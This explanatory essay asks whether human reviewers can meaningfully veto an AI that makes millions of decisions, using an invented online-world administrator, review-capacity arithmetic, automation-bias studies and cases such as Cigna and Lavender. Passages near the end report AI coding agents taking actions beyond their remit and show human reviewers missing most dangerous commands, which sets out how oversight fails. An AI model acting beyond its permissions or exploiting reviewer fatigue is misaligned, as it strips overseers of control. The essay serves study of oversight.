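# Whether a human veto can check an AI system that makes millions of decisions

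## What does it mean to hold a veto over an automated decision-maker?

An automated decision-maker is a computer system that makes decisions with little or no human involvement, such as which loan applicants get credit, which posts stay online, or how much help a job seeker receives. Some of these systems follow fixed rules and others use machine learning. All of them make mistakes, so many laws and company policies give a person the power to overrule them. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. This duty has not yet begun for the high-risk uses in the Act's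 Annex III. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the postponed starting date.

A veto is the power to stop or reverse a decision, but not necessarily to make a different one. A US president, for example, can send a bill back to Congress but cannot write another in its place. The most familiar way to use a veto is per-decision review, in which a person approves or rejects each decision before or soon after it takes effect.

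A rubber stamp is a reviewer who approves almost everything without an independent assessment. A 2025 essay on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog warned that overseers slip into this role too easily, because they are unable or perhaps unwilling to evaluate the machine's decisions. If a machine is right nearly every time, a conscientious reviewer will also approve nearly everything and will look the same as a rubber stamp in the logs. The difference is whether the reviewer would have noticed a bad decision, which can't be determined from the approval rate.

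### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a large online world and puts an AI in charge of administering it. The AI approves or removes messages, allows or blocks trades between players, and suspends or restores accounts. It makes 5 million decisions a day, and 1 in 1,000 of them is wrong. The company also employs 40 human reviewers, who each have six hours a day for reviews and need three minutes to review a case properly. Every reviewer has the authority to overrule any decision.

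Whether these forty people check the administrator depends on a few quantities that are easily confused. Coverage is the share of all decisions that a reviewer sees. The detection rate is the share of reviewed wrong decisions that reviewers recognise as wrong. If either is very low, most errors stand, however high the other is. The override rate is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change. It is a poor measure of quality on its own because it counts both real corrections and wrongful vetoes, in which a reviewer overrules a correct decision.

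### Where the person stands

The forty reviewers could do one of three jobs: approve each decision; watch the administrator run and step in when something looks wrong; or set the rules it works under, review its totals, and have engineers change the system when the totals look bad. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission named these positions human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command, respectively. The law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* summarises the group's view that the ability to intervene in every decision cycle is in many cases impossible, or not necessarily desirable.

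A more recent scheme, from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), sorts oversight by what the person acts on. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight deals with a system's behaviour over many cases, as when a developer notices over some weeks that a model has drifted, and retrains it. Approving each decision and watching the system run would both count as real-time oversight.

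A reviewer can find some faults only by looking at the totals. For example, no single suspended account would reveal that the administrator suspends speakers of one language twice as often as everyone else. But good totals don't help a player who has lost an account by mistake, and most people have the individual player in mind when they ask for a human veto. Philosophers who write about meaningful human control (roughly, control under which a system responds to human reasons and its conduct traces back to people who understand it) have tried to say when control at a distance is enough.

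Users of at least one system move away from approving each step as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default requires users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy rather than neglect, and argues against requiring people to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

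Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and readers can't tell from the figures whether users interrupted the actions that most needed interrupting. Programming is also relatively easy to oversee, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a user can run the code and see whether it works. But judging whether an account suspension was fair takes about as much effort as deciding whether to suspend the account.

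### Before and after a decision takes effect

A veto before a decision takes effect prevents harm that a later reversal may only partly repair. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, treats the interval before an output takes effect as the critical one. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) mentions systems that pick out people for arrest and search. An officer who reviews the case later may well release the suspect, but cannot undo the arrest.

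The online world has the same problem on a smaller scale. Restoring a deleted message an hour late does little harm, unless the message was about something happening in that hour. Undoing a trade is harder because the buyer may have resold the item, in which case the reversal takes property from someone who did nothing wrong. And if the administrator approves a message containing somebody's home address, a reviewer can take it down, but people who have already read it may remember the address.

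When decisions are easy to undo, the company can wait for complaints and have its reviewers spend their time on the cases that players contest. An irreversible decision has to be vetoed before it takes effect, so the company must hold it until a person has read it. This delays correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

How much this matters depends on how many decisions are irreversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by AI agents were, and a typical one was an email to a customer. A company could perhaps hold back so small a share. But the estimate is only a rough guide, because Claude itself classified the actions and judged each one separately, and a series of reversible actions can add up to something nobody can undo.

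A veto can also cover the whole system. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that operators have "stop-the-line" authority, the power to pause everything when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. A reviewer who sees the administrator suspending hundreds of innocent players would rather have this power than a veto over each suspension. But a pause also stops every correct decision, so fraudulent trades go through while the administrator is off.

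### What a reviewer needs in order to stop anything

Authority on its own does not make a reviewer effective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a working test. They start from the premise that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

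- Causal power: the person can change the outcome.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would help.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due.

Polish job centres are an example of a veto without causal power. Between 2014 and 2019, they used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had formal authority to override the category, but the EDPS recounts that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An override that a manager forbids is close to what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a control that only seems to do something, such as a broken stop button.

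An effective veto requires knowledge, which was missing in the Basque Country. Since 2010, the authorities there have used a score for the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner, first to help police officers and later to help judges. Both groups reportedly lacked the training to interpret the score, and in some instances they followed it without critical evaluation. A judge who cannot tell whether a score is sound may be free to depart from it, but has no good way of knowing when to do so.

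An example of failed self-control is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was watching television on her phone, as the EDPS recounts. US accident investigators also faulted Uber for doing too little to keep her attention on the road. The crash could also be classed as a failure of intentions. Sterz and colleagues note that people grow careless when a system works reliably for long enough, and that this carelessness can be seen as either a lapse of self-control or a change in what the person is trying to do.

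Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the power and understanding to override them, at least in theory, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Alexander Hamilton raised a similar concern in 1788, when he defended a fixed salary for the US president in *The Federalist 73* by arguing that "a power over a man's support is a power over his will". That concern also applies to the forty reviewers, who are paid by the company whose administrator they check.

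Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions are also the usual philosophical conditions for moral responsibility. A reviewer who lacks one of them is therefore not to blame for the errors that get through. Organisations often hold such reviewers responsible anyway, and Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

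The test comes from conceptual analysis, not experiments, and Sterz and colleagues set no thresholds for it. How much knowledge is enough depends on the setting. The test also describes a person facing a particular situation, so forty reviewers might pass it on every case they open and still have no epistemic access to the cases they never open.

### Whether volume empties the veto

The sceptical argument is that scale undermines these conditions. Organisations automate partly because machines decide faster than people. As the number of decisions grows, a reviewer has less time for each case, or none, and so learns less about it and loses epistemic access. In extreme cases, Sterz and colleagues add, the reviewer also loses causal power, because the chance to override has passed before anyone can act. Boredom and fatigue wear down self-control, and a quota can distort intentions, as the targets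 did at Robodebt. The reviewer still has written authority to overrule the system, but no longer has an effective veto.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which four groups of three people, all with expertise in the subject, had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they worked out where the AI tended to go wrong, or concentrated on borderline grades. The study was qualitative and meant to inform interface design, and the researchers chose the deadline, so it is better evidence about how people experience hurried review than about how many errors they miss.

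Volume may be blamed too much for poor human review. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) argues that people often review algorithmic output badly because machines and people decide in fundamentally different ways that don't combine well. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, can also occur without time pressure. If lack of time is the problem, more reviewers or fewer cases will help, and the EDPS checklist accordingly recommends a maximum workload per shift and realistic time for each review. But if people review machines badly even with enough time, a company could hire many more reviewers and gain little.

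The opposing view is that a veto can work without much use. Even the EDPS holds that a system needing frequent human intervention should not be in service at all, so everyone should hope for a low override rate. Hamilton answered critics who called the president's veto useless because presidents would rarely dare to use it. He replied that such a power often has a "silent" but "forcible" effect, because people who know that someone outside their control may block them are often restrained "by the bare apprehension of opposition".

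The threat of a veto can also influence an AI administrator's decisions, even if the AI itself anticipates nothing, because the people who build it can anticipate vetoes. If they know that a reviewer may pull out any decision, reverse it and count it against them, they have a reason to fix the system first, and they can use past reversals to retrain it. Vetoes might then be rare because the threat of them had already led the builders to fix the system.

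But every bill reaches the president's desk, and the president has time to read it. The threat of a veto restrains only people who expect their decisions to be reviewed. Hamilton worried more about timid presidents than rash ones. Wrongful vetoes didn't trouble him, because he thought stopping a number of bad laws was worth losing a few good ones. That trade is harder to accept when nearly all of the decisions are correct. How much anyone need fear the forty reviewers depends first on how much of the administrator's work they can check in a day.

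## How many of the decisions can people review?

The administrator makes about 5,000 wrong decisions a day. To correct one of them, a reviewer has to open it, recognise that it is wrong, and veto it before the damage is done. Each step loses some of the errors that got through the step before, so the shares multiply:

*share of errors corrected = coverage × detection rate × chance that the veto takes effect in time*

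The last factor includes only errors that someone has recognised. The formula holds if reviewers are about as likely to open a wrong decision as a correct one, as they are when they choose cases at random. If they can tell beforehand which decisions look doubtful, they will see a larger share of the errors than of all decisions, and the formula should use that share of errors instead of coverage.

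### What forty reviewers can do in a day

The forty reviewers work a combined 240 hours a day. If they signed off on all 5 million decisions, they would have 0.17 seconds for each. At three minutes a case, they can review 4,800 a day, or 0.096% of the total. Reviewing every decision at that pace would take about 41,700 people, more than a thousand times the present staff.

If the reviewers recognise half of the errors they open and every veto comes in time, they correct 0.048% of the errors, or between two and three of the day's 5,000. If better training enabled them to recognise every error they open, they would correct about five.

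The company could also shorten the reviews. At 90 seconds a case, the reviewers would open 9,600 cases a day, about ten of them wrong. If the detection rate fell from 50% to 30%, they would catch 2.9 errors a day, up from 2.4. By this count, shorter reviews catch more errors as long as coverage rises faster than the detection rate falls. The gain ends when reviewers no longer have time to read. At 0.17 seconds a case, they could open every case but would presumably catch no errors.

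A system's accuracy alone isn't enough to work out how much of its work people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy, when they worked alone, differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Even the lower share would mean almost 1.5 million reviews a day in the online world.

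### Wrongful vetoes

Suppose the forty reviewers draw their 4,800 cases at random and wrongly veto 1% of the correct decisions they read. About 5 of the 4,800 decisions are wrong, and the reviewers catch half of those, or about 2. They also wrongly veto about 48 of the 4,795 correct decisions. A player whose case went to a reviewer would be about ten times as likely to end up with a wrong decision as a player whose case did not.

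Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. When errors are rare, even a careful reviewer reads so many correct decisions that wrongly vetoing a small share of them produces more errors than the reviewer catches. Hiring more reviewers does not help, because 41,700 of them with the same accuracy would correct 2,500 errors a day and introduce about 50,000 new ones. To correct as many errors as they introduced, they could wrongly veto only about 1 in 2,000 correct decisions.

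But the two kinds of error can do very different amounts of harm, which a count doesn't measure. With 20 wrongful vetoes for each good one, review does more good than harm if correcting an error does more than 20 times as much good as a wrongful veto does harm. That is plausible if the good vetoes mostly restore accounts that players had built up over years, while the wrongful ones mostly restore spam that someone can delete again. It is much less plausible if the wrongful vetoes restore the accounts of people who were defrauding other players.

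The result also depends heavily on which cases the reviewers get. If 1 in 10 of the 4,800 were wrong, instead of 1 in 1,000, the same reviewers would make 240 good vetoes and 43 bad ones. Wrongful vetoes are easier to find than missed errors because they are all among the day's fifty or so vetoes, which a colleague could reread in two and a half hours. To find the errors that nobody vetoed, someone would have to read millions of decisions.

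### When cases arrive faster than reviewers clear them

Reviewers who check a random sample can stop at the end of the day with nothing outstanding. When a law or a promise to customers entitles everyone in some group to a human review, any cases the reviewers don't finish carry over to the next day. Suppose the company promises a review to every player who appeals, and 5,000 players appeal each day. If the reviewers clear 4,800, the backlog grows by 200 a day. After a year, 73,000 players are waiting, and a new appeal takes about fifteen days to reach a reviewer. After two years, it takes about thirty.

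A backlog can build up even when the reviewers seem to have time to spare. *Queue & AI* (2026) applies queueing theory to people who check AI-drafted work, and includes failed work that returns to the queue. If 4,500 appeals arrive each day, the forty reviewers can apparently keep up. But if one review in ten fails and the case returns, they face 5,000 reviews a day, and the backlog grows as before.

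In the same model, AI can reduce the average time a person spends on a task and still make everyone wait longer. The standard formula for one worker and randomly arriving tasks is

*average wait = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))*

where λ is the number of tasks arriving per minute, E[S²] is the average of the squared task times, and ρ is the share of the time that the worker is busy. Squaring gives the long tasks extra weight. Suppose a task arrives every 12.5 minutes on average and takes an employee 10 minutes. The average wait is 20 minutes. The employee then starts working from AI drafts: nine in ten take 3 minutes to check, but the tenth goes wrong and takes 50 minutes in all. The average task now takes only 7.7 minutes, yet the average wait rises to 27. The formula also shows why a team can't run at full capacity. As ρ approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows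 without limit.

Managers and waiting customers can see a backlog, but mostly not the errors that reviewers miss. If a manager cuts the time for each appeal from three minutes to two, the forty reviewers can clear 7,200 a day and the backlog starts to shrink at once. If the reviewers catch fewer errors as a result, nobody will know unless somebody tests for it. Reviewers also feel pressure to hurry, because every extra minute on one case delays all the cases behind it.

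Some evidence on how reviewers behave when they have less time for each decision comes from patent offices. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours for each application. After being promoted, they searched less for prior art and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

### Limiting what enters review

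Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for when AI agents act faster and in greater volume than their overseers can follow. Their report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warns that this can begin unnoticed, long before any particular failure gets through. Like the EDPS, they recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. The organisation would track how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how many planted errors the reviewers catch. If the load exceeded the maximum, the organisation would have to slow the system down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers.

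Reviewers might even catch more errors if they are sent fewer cases. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who approves or blocks risky actions by a programming agent. The reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 50 reviews, then got steadily worse until reliability reached a set minimum. When an automatic filter sent the reviewer 72% of the actions, 22% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39% when it sent every action. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, so the exact percentages mean little outside the model. It is still a reason to run the experiment on real reviewers.

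Naito proposes limiting what enters review. In Naito's argument, reviewers can keep up only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of submissions, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Otherwise, some submissions go unread and others get less attention than they need. If the load (V × L) grows by a fixed percentage each year while hiring adds a fixed number of reviewers, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there is at the start. At 30% annual growth with no further hiring, doubling the staff delays that point by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load delays it by 11.4 years. Naito prefers measures that slow growth, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before the load exceeds capacity.

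Naito's proposal is meant for patent offices, journals and, with more caution, courts, where outsiders decide how much to submit and AI has made submitting easy. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. Under the proposal, an institution would cap the total time its reviewers spend, limit how many submissions each verified person can make, and score each submission by things anyone can count, such as pages and patent claims. People who exceeded the limits would have to give up some of their own time, for example by waiting. No one would have to judge a submission's quality before letting it in. The preprint server arXiv took a step in this direction in 2026 by limiting each submitter to two submissions a month.

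A cap on reviewers' hours protects the quality of review, but the backlog still grows without limit if the institution admits more work than its reviewers can clear. Nobody has tried the scheme, so Naito simulated it with assumed parameters and found that it delayed overload by a median of three years. In the typical run, more than 90% of the demand was beyond the reviewers' capacity by year 20, with or without the scheme.

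Unlike a patent office, the company that runs the online world controls the machine that makes the decisions. It could limit how many trades a player makes in a day, or stop policing the smallest trades. But for forty people to read every remaining decision carefully, the company would have to cut 99.9% of the decisions, and it would then have little need for an automated administrator.

### Seconds per case

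Some organisations have had people sign off machine output in seconds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two US news organisations, reported that the health insurer Cigna used an algorithm to pick out claims in which the test or treatment did not match the diagnosis, and that company doctors then signed the denials in batches. The doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. A former Cigna doctor said that signing a batch of fifty took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds a claim. The forty reviewers would have about that long for each decision if they signed off everything. Even at 1.2 seconds each, they would get through only 14% of the administrator's decisions.

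Former employees said that the doctors did not open the patients' files. If so, coverage was complete, but the doctors had almost no way to detect the algorithm's mistakes.

Cigna could have had doctors review these claims individually. At three minutes each, 300,000 claims would have kept about 60 doctors busy for the two months, which is expensive but possible for an insurer with 18 million customers. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team designed the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors. Before the system existed, Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them. The company also expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so mistaken denials would rarely create extra work.

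Cigna's managers also set how quickly doctors should review more complicated cases. Dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to a follow-up article reposted by PNHP, a US doctors' group. Some doctors objected that they could not do the job well in that time.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. A federal judge allowed part of a proposed class action against Cigna to go ahead, as Courthouse News reported in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, according to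 a joint stipulation in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026).

The other well-known case is military. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that the Israeli army used an AI system named Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one of Abraham's sources normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands of civilian deaths*, relays the report's claims that the list held as many as 37,000 names at one point and that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. On those figures, about 3,700 people on the list would have been there by mistake. Checking a target's sex can catch such a mistake only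 when the person is a woman.

The Israeli military rejects this account. Its statement, *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (Guardian, 2024), calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that the military uses any AI system to identify terrorists. It adds that military directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Officers could have spent 20 seconds on a target even under such a directive, so the statement does not settle how long they took. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully assess the claims without access to the military's systems.

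If the officers' accounts are accurate, they could probably have spent more than 20 seconds on a decision to kill someone, but the army did not require them to. One officer spoke of doing "dozens of them every day", in the Guardian text carried by Magzter's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*. Four dozen targets would take 16 minutes at 20 seconds each, and less than two and a half hours at three minutes each. The officers may have had plenty of other work, and Meyer reports that they considered the list too long, and most of the people on it too unimportant, for a longer check.

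## Why do reviewers approve decisions that are wrong?

Giving reviewers more than 20 seconds helps only if they spend the extra time looking for mistakes. In experiments, people often accept a machine's wrong answer even when they have the evidence against it and time to read it. They do so for several reasons, and a measure that addresses one may not address the others.

### Following the machine

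Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a reviewer confirms a suspension that the player did not deserve. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published the best-known experiment on how people miss events that a computer aid doesn't announce and follow its wrong instructions. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students flew simulated flights and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and the students using it missed 41% of them. Students without the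 aid, who had to watch the gauges, missed 3% of the same events. The aid gave wrong instructions for six other events, and students followed them 65% of the time.

The aid still did more good than harm. Students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events on average, compared with 84 for those without it. An organisation that measured only total performance would be right to keep the aid, but might never notice that its staff had started making a new kind of mistake.

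Professionals also act on false automated warnings. In a flight simulation described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, the same pilots said such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire.

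Experience seems to help reviewers catch wrong suggestions, but even very experienced reviewers often miss them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

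Complacency is the related habit of checking a machine less because it has been reliable. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias as failures of attention. A person may stop looking at the underlying information, or look at it without taking it in. If they are right, a record that a reviewer opened the file is weak evidence that the reviewer considered its contents.

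### Long shifts and rare errors

In 1943, the British Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand and report its occasional double jumps. Even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive throughout the test, which lasted two hours or more, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*. Psychologists call the decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a vigilance decrement of 15% within 30 minutes on a monotonous task.

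Klein and Feltmate (2025) set out two possible explanations in *The vigilance decrement* for why tired watchers miss more targets. They may become less able to tell a target from everything else. Or they may be as able as before but want stronger evidence before they report anything, which also means fewer false alarms. A company that wanted fewer wrongful vetoes might not mind the second change much.

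Reviewers can also miss errors because errors are rare, even if they start out alert. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes this effect in a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the images in such tasks stay on the screen until the person moves on, whereas the signals in vigilance tests disappear. People who missed a target in an image could therefore have looked longer.

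The effect also occurs among trained radiologists and US airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In breast cancer screening, about three or four women in a thousand have cancer. Wrong decisions in the invented online world are rarer than that, at one in a thousand.

Some of this shift towards approval is reasonable. Suppose a reviewer considers a missed error and a wrongful veto equally bad. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer should veto a decision only if

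*P(evidence | wrong) / P(evidence | correct) > (1 − p) / p*

where p is the share of decisions that are wrong. If half of them are wrong, any evidence that favours "wrong" is enough. If 1 in 1,000 is wrong, the evidence must be more than 999 times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a correct one. The stricter standard is a mistake only if missed errors do much more harm than wrongful vetoes, as they do in cancer screening.

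Stricter standards are only part of the explanation. People also stop paying attention when they rarely find anything, and a reviewer who isn't thinking about a case isn't applying any standard of evidence to it. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. It attributes most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

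### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Programming agents create the conditions for all of these problems at once, because their users approve one routine action after another and rarely see a dangerous one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a large experiment on how well people review actions under these conditions.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, since only the text on the screen had changed.

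The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

Human testers added almost nothing to the automated check. It missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only six of them. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

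Anthropic published these figures while making auto mode the default, so it again had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also weren't protecting their own projects, and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered much. A programmer whose own company's database was at risk might have read more carefully, but might also have been under pressure from a deadline.

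The headline comparison also leaves out wrongful vetoes. A check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones and be useless, so the 89% means little without the share of safe commands the check also blocked. The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. It shows fatigue only if the testers who saw the command late were otherwise about as careful as those who saw it early.

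In a blog post on the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constantly asking people for approval does not keep them safe. But he noted that the automated check had missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

People did much better in a smaller, preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). One group of 34 people had to approve the agent's actions as it worked, and each person saw seven actions that went beyond what the agent should have been doing. They stopped 60% of these and approved the rest. Problems came up more than once, which may have kept people alert, and the actions were different from Anthropic's. The results, 14% and 60%, are too far apart for either to serve as a general detection rate for human reviewers.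 The difference matters little for the forty reviewers, because they open only about five of the day's 5,000 errors.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which is more informative. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely. They may also just have more opinions about plans, since a user can dislike an approach that is safe.

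Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive reviewer enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, points out that approval prompts show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A short command can start a long script that the user has never seen. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

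### When checking doesn't pay

A reviewer who approves a decision can go on to the next case, but one who vetoes it usually has to explain why and may have to defend the veto to a manager. Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. People who thought well of AI also corrected fewer.

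The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that productivity targets and the approval of superiors can make it rational for an official to go along with a machine. On this view, Robodebt's staff were responding sensibly to the targets their managers had set, and training them to think more critically would not have addressed the cause.

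An economic model makes the argument precise. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, imagines a recruiter who must decide whether a candidate is good. A machine gives the recruiter a signal, from which the recruiter works out P, the probability that the candidate is good. The recruiter can also examine the application personally. This always gives the right answer, but takes effort that costs C, where being right is worth 1. The recruiter makes the effort only if

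*C ≤ P ≤ 1 − C*

or in other words, only if the machine has left enough doubt. A more accurate machine leaves less doubt, so the recruiter examines fewer applications.

Suppose that half of the candidates are good and that C is 0.1. If the machine alone would be right 75% of the time, the recruiter follows it without checking in 20% of cases, and 1.0% of the final decisions are wrong. If the machine alone would be right 87.5% of the time, the recruiter follows it without checking in 59% of cases, and the share of wrong decisions rises to 1.6%, even though the machine is more accurate. With a machine that is right 97% of the time, the share falls to 0.7%, because the machine makes few errors for the recruiter to catch.

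The same rule gives the forty reviewers little reason to read anything. If 1 in 1,000 of the administrator's decisions is wrong, reading a case is worthwhile for a reviewer only if the effort is less than a thousandth of what the reviewer gains by being right. The players might gain much more from the check, but the reviewers have to make the effort.

Dell'Acqua also ran an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés and judged the applicants' mathematical ability. The applicants had taken a maths test, so Dell'Acqua could score the recruiters' judgments. Some recruiters had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, some had one that was right about 75% of the time, and some had none. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They also spent less time and effort on each résumé and were more likely to select the candidates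 their AI recommended without further thought.

The loss of accuracy was small and may not be real. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 74.4% of the time with the better AI, 75.4% with the worse one and 72.3% with none. The difference between the two AIs was barely statistically significant, on a measure that also included the recruiters' confidence. Collins doubts that the difference would replicate, but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

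Collins also draws the opposite practical conclusion, that the firm would have done better to leave the recruiters out. Recruiters who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have been right 85% of the time, so by this measure they did not defer enough.

### Losing the skill to judge

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more of a job a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare occasions when they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to people who supervise AI agents, and argue that long use of AI wears down the skills they need to do so. New staff may be worse off than veterans because they may never acquire those skills. If the online world hires reviewers who have never moderated a community,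 they will have learned what a fair suspension looks like mostly from the administrator's own decisions.

Loss of skill is harder to test than automation bias, because skills fade over months and most experiments last an hour or two. Some evidence comes from medicine, where a 2025 observational study at several centres reported a risk of deskilling among endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after they had worked with AI. Because the study was observational, something else that changed over the same period could explain the result. Spatola describes experimental work in which people who got direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more over time, and were then less able to detect even obvious errors. They may have stopped using their skills without losing them.

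### Doctors with a failing AI

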